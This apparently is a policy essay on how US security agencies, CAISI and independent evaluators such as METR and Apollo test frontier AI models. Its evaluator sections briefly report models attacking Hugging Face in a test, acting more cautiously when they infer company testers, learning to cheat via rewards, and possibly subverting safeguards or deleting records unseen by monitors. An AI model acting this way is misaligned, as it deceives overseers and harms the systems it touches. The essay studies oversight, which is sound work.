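In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction, citing people familiar with the matter, in a story republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials had already made the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies, but it had lost its clearest advantage over a secret tester, the ability to publish its assessments.

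The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and later that month UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both assessments cover Chinese models, for which the administration may have made an exception, since its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them. If so, CAISI could still publish findings that embarrass foreign companies but not American ones, which would be a serious flaw in a supposedly neutral evaluator.

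The centre also stopped publishing some findings about Chinese models. In August Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked why it no longer published results on propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan specifically calls for that work, but the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on it.

The instruction applied to assessments of particular models, so ABC News' statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad if "research" includes work on methods. NIST published draft guidance on testing in August. In October Scale AI released the DualChem benchmark through its partnership with the centre. Such work can help others design tests, but they can't learn from it whether a given model is dangerous.

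The companies did not welcome the centre's decline. OpenAI called for it to have more money and responsibility, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised its ability to run sophisticated tests. OpenAI has seen the tests, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Hindustan Times cites analysts who think security officials might slow the release of models they consider risky, so a company might prefer a friendly civilian tester with no power to stop a release.

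### Closer ties to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because of this arrangement, critics fear that the centre will mute its findings. A permanent director and regular publication make it easier for an institute to resist political pressure, and CAISSI had neither.

Some people defend the arrangement because they think closer ties to President Trump's circle could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a translation of the Associated Press story. The argument is serious because distance from the White House had not protected the centre. It was in the Commerce Department when it lost both directors and was ordered to stop publishing. It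 also was not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme for coordinating reports of security flaws, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. Staff who can speak directly to the president's advisers might at least be heard before officials decide whether to block a model.

UK AISI has continued to publish detailed results on American companies' models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, despite its close ties to the British government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISSI could have similar influence without losing its value as a civilian tester if the White House let it publish results on American models as well as Chinese ones.

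## The case for tests designed by intelligence agencies

Some dangers are hard to judge without secret knowledge. Suppose a civilian tester asks a model how to shape the explosives in a nuclear bomb and gets a long, confident answer. The developer has a serious problem if the answer is right, but the tester can't tell whether it is, because US law makes the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone works it out. A good list of test questions would also be sensitive, since it would show readers which problems a bomb-maker has to solve.

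Much more of what hackers know is public, but intelligence agencies still have advantages in testing for hacking ability. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and watches foreign services try to break into American ones, so its staff should know which steps of a real attack are difficult. It also learns of unpublished software flaws. A test built from these would avoid the problem OpenAI had with ExploitBench, because a model can't have read about a flaw that appears only in classified files.

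Intelligence agencies can also test a model against the government's own secret networks. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested Mythos this way, and that it found weaknesses in highly sensitive systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, told a Senate committee that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". But the unnamed official who spoke to the Associated Press said the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the weaknesses in those hours. UK AISI's small, undefended simulations could not have shown even that the model could find weaknesses in these systems.

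Secrecy can also protect the test. Hickok (2026) criticizes the American arrangements in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A foreign intelligence service that read the test would learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult and, from the gaps, which ones it may have overlooked. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train a model to score just below a published threshold. These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the exact passing score, but weaker reasons to hide a general description of the danger, which OpenAI already publishes for its own "Critical" level.

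### The nuclear classifier

The clearest example of secret knowledge improving an AI safeguard comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. The NNSA is not an intelligence agency, but like one, it must use secrets to check a product made by people who are not allowed to see them.

The agency began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a top-secret government system, where specialists could ask questions they couldn't type into a public website. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had used what they learned to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The classifier has to distinguish someone who wants to build a weapon from a student asking about reactors or a patient asking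 about radiation treatment.

The NNSA first drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written so that the agency could lawfully share it with Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic built the classifier from this list. It then wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which compared them with the labels its experts expected. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments.

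Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raising no false alarms on the harmless ones. When Anthropic began using it on real conversations, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second check that considered more context cleared them. It also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

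These results are promising, but the test was small. If 100 of the artificial prompts were harmless, for instance, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3% even though the test produced no false alarms. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms. The accuracy figure also depends on the mixture of prompts, and real users ask about bombs far less often than testers do.

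Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in an interview with Wired in October 2025 that if Anthropic had not trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, poor answers might show only that the model lacked the information. They would not prove that the NNSA had asked the right questions. Outsiders can't resolve this, since the questions and answers are secret. But the NNSA supplied the judgement that only it could make and left the engineering to Anthropic, so it did not need to design everything itself.

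### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave security agencies a much larger role in testing AI models for hacking. It lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump had planned to sign that earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

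Section 3 of the order, in the text that the Federal Register published, sets up the process as follows:

1. The treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had to consult the White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary through the director of NIST.
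2. The director of the NSA determines what counts as a covered frontier model. The director consults the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
3. The agencies in the first step also design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use apply to that access.
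5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen critical infrastructure.
6. Nothing in the section authorises the government to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

NIST has even less influence than the first step suggests. It can advise on how to measure hacking ability, but the order does not require the NSA's director to consult anyone from the Commerce Department about which models are covered. It is also unclear from the order whether the director only sets the threshold or rules on each model. Hickok reads it as giving the director the final decision on each model.

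The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it before the public does. The ban on licensing only stops officials from using section 3 to create a licence. They keep their other powers, such as export controls.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money. It warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, that a major developer could refuse to take part, and that the sensitive details agencies collect about models could attract hackers. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, says the industry fears that the voluntary system will later become mandatory.

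### The 2024 memorandum

In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden made the civilian institute that later became CAISI the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. He assigned the NSA to develop classified hacking tests in coordination with the institute.

| Task | October 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | Civilian institute is the main contact | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the framework |
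| Hacking tests | Institute runs voluntary tests; NSA develops classified ones in coordination with it | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop classified tests and consult NIST |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | NNSA, in coordination with the institute and the NSA | Not covered |
| Chemical and biological tests | Institute runs voluntary tests; it plans classified ones with the Energy and Homeland Security departments | Not covered |
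| Judging a model dangerous | Institute passes its own or other agencies' findings to the developer | Director of the NSA determines which models are covered |

Biden's approach gave each secret subject to the agency that knew it best, while companies dealt mainly with one civilian institute. The institute would have more easily noticed when two agencies were testing the same thing or when a subject was going untested. But the approach relied on the institute having enough staff and influence to coordinate much larger security agencies, which seems doubtful given its later troubles.

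The memorandum's formal status is uncertain. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued. The Congressional Research Service's account of the June 2026 policies mentions the revocation of Biden's order but not the memorandum. In practice, Trump's newer instructions now cover many of the same subjects. Three days after his own executive order, he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. In it, he told the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on AI security, including through joint testing, and to give national security staff access to the most advanced models.

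### The undisclosed framework

The agencies finished their framework by the deadline, and the White House announced its completion on 3 August but did not publish the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Only companies that take part can see the final version, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which names those three and Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

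Officials told developers that same month that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter. One argument for the exclusion is that a government can download and test such a model after release without anyone's permission. But testing it then is too late to give American banks and hospitals a head start on repairs, which is a large part of the framework's purpose. A review before release would arguably be more valuable for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies of them, whereas it can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. Open-weight models can also be dangerous, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 showed when it completed UK AISI's simulated attack. Kimi's developer is very unlikely to have volunteered the model to the NSA, but an American company might volunteer its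 own.

The NSA wants access to "all" models so that it can use them as well as test them, which goes beyond the framework. According to ExecutiveGov, access might mean using a company's online service, running a model on a government system or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased model, or whether the voluntary process was fully running.

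### Whether releases wait for government approval

The order does not create a licence, but developers may still wait for permission in practice. Officials and companies have revealed so little that it is hard to be sure.

In its most forceful intervention, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply, but said the security concern did not justify the directive. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders asked the government to lift it, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government used an export control order and that the models stayed offline for 19 days. The episode shows that officials can block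 a model without a licensing law, but it provides little evidence about the NSA's benchmark, which the agencies had not yet finished.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The restricted stage lasted two weeks. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but a White House official told it that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

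The best evidence is a list of withheld records that the government had to produce in a lawsuit over the framework. The list includes 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they completed the framework and were still doing so after OpenAI released Astra.

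Government review also seems to have become routine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company submitted Astra and found the process "productive", according to CBS News. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. UK AISI did test Astra before its release.

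The evidence strongly suggests that developers now wait for the government to clear the first outside users of their best hacking models, but there is less evidence that they wait for approval of a general release. Nobody has published an example of the government rejecting a covered model after review, with the developer either complying or releasing it anyway. De Mooy thinks the companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If she is right, they are under pressure to comply even though the arrangement is legally voluntary.

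### Public standards and oversight

Critics object that nobody outside the process can tell what standard a model has to meet. Hickok points out that staff without security clearances may not learn how their own company's model scored, and that many of the people who defend critical infrastructure may not either. An engineer who knows only that a model is "covered" can't easily tell which ability caused the problem or whether a new safeguard has fixed it.

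De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review models before release, and she proposes a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades officials have published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping some of their methods secret. A manufacturer can therefore tell whether the rules apply to its product. De Mooy suggests that officials could similarly publish the abilities that trigger a review, or a rough screen based on computing power, and keep the detailed tests classified.

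A public limit on hacking ability would be less precise than one on encryption, because a model's hacking score depends on how the testers run the test, while anyone who measures an encryption key will get the same length. But a small company could still use the limit to decide whether to contact the government, and the NSA could publish it without revealing any test questions.

Oversight is another weakness. The order does not require the agencies to give Congress an unclassified summary, and it gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Supporters can reply that the congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and can receive secret briefings. That is better than no oversight, but members of Congress can't discuss those briefings with most outside experts, who are most likely to notice a badly designed test. Under one proposal, outside assessors would check the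 classified benchmark. The administration made the problem worse by telling CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which left the public with less civilian work to compare with the secret results.

The process also covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Hickok adds that the order omits privacy, civil liberties and public safety. A defender could reasonably say that the NSA should test what it knows about and leave other subjects to bodies such as CAISSI, but Trump gave no agency an equivalent power to declare a model covered because of chemical or biological risks. The government's most formal process is therefore for the danger that its intelligence agencies happen to understand best.

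### The NSA as a user of the models

Like a civilian institute, the NSA has no AI model to sell, but it wants to use the models it tests. A model good at finding software flaws would help the agency defend American networks and break into foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to examine models for offensive and defensive purposes.

The NSA's interest in seeing new models early could affect which models are covered. If it set a low threshold, more developers would be asked to give the government early access, but more companies would also face restrictions. The NSA might also leave its best hacking methods out of the benchmark, for fear that a developer or a spy inside a company would learn them. The test would then miss some of the abilities the agency was best placed to recognise.

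The agency also has to decide what to do with software flaws that a model finds. Software companies would want to repair them, while intelligence officers might prefer to keep some for spying. The order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find flaws and distribute repairs, and it allows restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review. But because the framework is secret, a developer's customers can't know whether those restrictions would stop the NSA from using an unreleased model to attack somebody else.

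An agency that both uses and tests AI has some advantages. If it relies on AI to protect its own networks, it has a strong reason to measure it accurately, and its staff may learn more from using a model every day than from a short test. But the NSA's place in the Defense Department creates another conflict. Anthropic has objected to some of the ways the military might use its models, and Hickok notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted of having "kicked" the company out of the department's building. Even if the NSA's staff tested Anthropic's models fairly, the company would find it hard to be sure of that without seeing the benchmark.

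### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of political power, has tried to make the framework public. It requested records under the Freedom of Information Act in August 2026 and sued on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The group supports rigorous testing, but it complains that the White House is choosing which companies can release models and which customers can use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

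The group sued the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, but not the NSA. It asked the court to make them finish searching by 15 September and hand over whatever they could by the end of that month, according to Protect Democracy (2026). It then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. The benchmark's questions would therefore stay secret even if the group won everything it asked for.

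On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government says disclosing it could cause "grave damage to national security", and also claims protection for presidential communications and legal advice. It is withholding the messages about trusted partners partly because they come from companies' confidential customer lists. That reason is more persuasive, because a company may have good commercial reasons to hide who its customers are, and publishing the list would reveal to hackers which organisations have an advanced model.

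The government's reason for withholding the framework is harder to reconcile with Constantin's report in August that the document was unclassified when the White House announced it. The national security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the earlier description may have been wrong. The government also says it can't separate out even one passage for release, which is surprising for a document it had shared with several private companies.

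The records contain little about the government's legal authority. The only record the government cites on this question is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which it is also withholding. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

### The NSA and NIST's cryptography standards

The NSA's work on cryptography, the use of mathematics to keep messages secret, is a precedent for asking an intelligence agency to help write technical standards. NIST writes the US civilian cryptography standards and has relied on the NSA's advice for decades, even though the NSA also gathers intelligence. The US government needs strong cryptography to protect its own communications, but the NSA can read foreign communications more easily if other people's cryptography is weak.

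This arrangement had mixed results in the 1970s, when the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, adopted a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard. Outside experts suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's unexplained internal tables. In 1994 an IBM designer revealed that the tables in fact protected the cipher against a powerful attack, which IBM and the NSA had known about for years before academics published it. They had kept quiet so as not to reveal the attack. But the NSA had also weakened the standard by favouring a short, 56-bit key, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that found such a key in less than three days.

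In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA authority over the security of some unclassified computer systems, which alarmed legislators and businesses. Congress tried to put a civilian agency in charge with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems, with technical advice from the NSA where appropriate. But in 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that created a joint working group with equal numbers from each. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later concluded that the agreement appeared to give the NSA more authority than legislators had intended.

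The most damaging case began in 2006, when NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method the NSA had written for generating the random numbers that cryptographic programs use as keys. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. At each step, the generator has a secret number s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

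The weakness lies in the choice of P and Q. Suppose that whoever chose them knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output and tries the 65,536 possible values of its 16 missing bits to recover the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The person can now predict every later output, and with them the keys of anyone using the generator. Without d, finding the relationship between P and Q is thought to be practically impossible.

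Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possibility in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew d, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and removed it from the standard. An outside panel told NIST that it needed enough in-house expertise to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Others could exploit the method too. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its network security software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Q with a different point, which would have let whoever chose it decrypt customers' traffic.

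This history partly supports both sides of the argument about AI tests. The NSA knew about unpublished attacks, and its knowledge improved a public standard. But when the agency's two missions conflicted, it apparently weakened a standard that Americans also relied on. NIST did not have the expertise or independence to stop it, even though the law had put NIST in charge. Executive Order 14409 makes NIST only an adviser, which is a weaker position than the 1987 act gave it.

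The NSA has less to gain from a bad AI benchmark than from a weak random number generator. A faulty hacking test would not let the agency read anyone's messages, and might leave American networks exposed to a model it had misjudged. The NSA can also help write public guidance. In autumn 2026 it worked with CAISI and CISA on ten published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG only because NIST had published the method. Researchers outside the government will have no similar opportunity to find mistakes, deliberate or accidental, in a classified benchmark.

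## The case for independent evaluators

An independent evaluator has no model to sell, and no president can dismiss its director. It can also specialize in one kind of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) shows that by late 2025 SecureBio was testing models for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking, METR for sabotage and the ability to automate AI research, and Apollo Research for deception. A government institute has to cover all of these dangers with one budget. When several outside groups study the same danger, they can compete to develop better methods, and readers can compare their findings.

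In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a study in which it gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. When a model inferred that the person worked for an AI company, it tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average. But if a model can detect that its maker's staff are testing it, the company may see slightly better behaviour than the public will.

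Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test a model that is already available. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes early 2025 assessments of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR carried out without the company's involvement. To test an unreleased model, or to see how a company trains and monitors it, evaluators need the developer to cooperate. A developer can hire them for a single evaluation or let them work inside the company for longer. Some legislators also want developers to use auditors accredited by a public body.

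### Contracts for a single evaluation

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. It chooses the evaluator, the subject and the dates, and the evaluator designs the test. OpenAI describes this as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular ability.

Independent evaluators have considerable freedom but very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and that SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator will probably run a test it has already built, even if a different one would suit the new model better. It also sees the model only near the end of development, so it may learn nothing about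 what happened during training.

The company usually reviews the results before the evaluator publishes them. It may remove confidential passages, and it often writes its own summary of the findings. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Such a clause is reasonable if "confidential" refers to how a model is trained, but much less so if the company can apply the word to any evidence of a failure.

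### Amodei's proposal

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that a short evaluation before release would not have covered. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing AI development: that attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He proposed embedded evaluators as the first step, because outsiders otherwise could not verify that a company was keeping its promise to slow down.

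Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines embedded evaluators as a third-party team with ongoing, "employee-like" access to a developer. They would have three jobs:

- verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments;
- report incidents;
- help assess whether models behave as their developers intend, a property called alignment, and whether the training process itself is sound.

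Giving independent evaluators employee-like access has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea immediately and called on governments to require it of other leading developers. Sam Altman replied that it was "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

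Embedding evaluators inside companies could change who designs the tests. An outsider with a one-week contract can test only for problems it already knows to look for, while someone who reads incident reports and talks to engineers every day may discover a problem that nobody has tested for and build a test around it. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, said such evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

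### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The companies and evaluators then had to negotiate terms. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. Anthropic disputed this account of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

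On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

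Anthropic is worried about sharing details of its architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. The six evaluators keep their work from other METR researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic expects an evaluator to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

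Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does. It says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. For now, only METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised. If SecureBio found a biological danger that METR's team lacked the expertise to recognise, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing the finding.

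### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

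On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
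| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
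| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Training runs, which it studies with its own tools | Lessons and findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so METR has good reason to study it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that METR can decide what to look for and how to test the model. But METR must stay within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

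Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' safeguards.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each claim requires a different kind of evidence. To check the training claim, Apollo can examine the code, the rewards and the reasoning that models wrote during training. It can also question versions of a model that OpenAI saved partway through. Records of internal use matter more for the claim about past attempts, since a model might behave well in a test but badly while doing a real job. The claim about detection is so important because finding no attempts would mean little if OpenAI's monitors could not recognise one.

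UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only claims, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. It may also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects that conclusion, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

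The rule about conversations is more restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently, perhaps from computer records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might never learn about the monitor.

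### Employee-like access

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

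OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three have criticised the new arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance against OpenAI, but another, Mikita Balesni, says he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. The firings could also make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators, whatever the formal rules allow.

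More basically, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job in Amodei's definition. Transluce, whose current assessment lasts six weeks, may come closest in an eight-week study planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions. The four agreements still give outsiders more time and evidence than they usually get before a release, but OpenAI has kept most of the power to decide what they investigate.

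### The White House accord

OpenAI said its agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

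1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company corrects problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

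According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a monitor to catch only attempts to steal passwords, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended while a model deletes its own records. An evaluator with more freedom would ask whether the company should also monitor for such deletions.

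Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have their board committees review compliance.

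Companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards. A good auditor could use that month to help them avoid weak standards, but might then have to judge rules it had helped to write. Companies hire their own auditors and face no penalty for missing a date. Trump has called the accord morally binding, though it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its main value may be that reporters, investors and legislators now have dates on which to ask each company what it has done.

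### Accredited auditors

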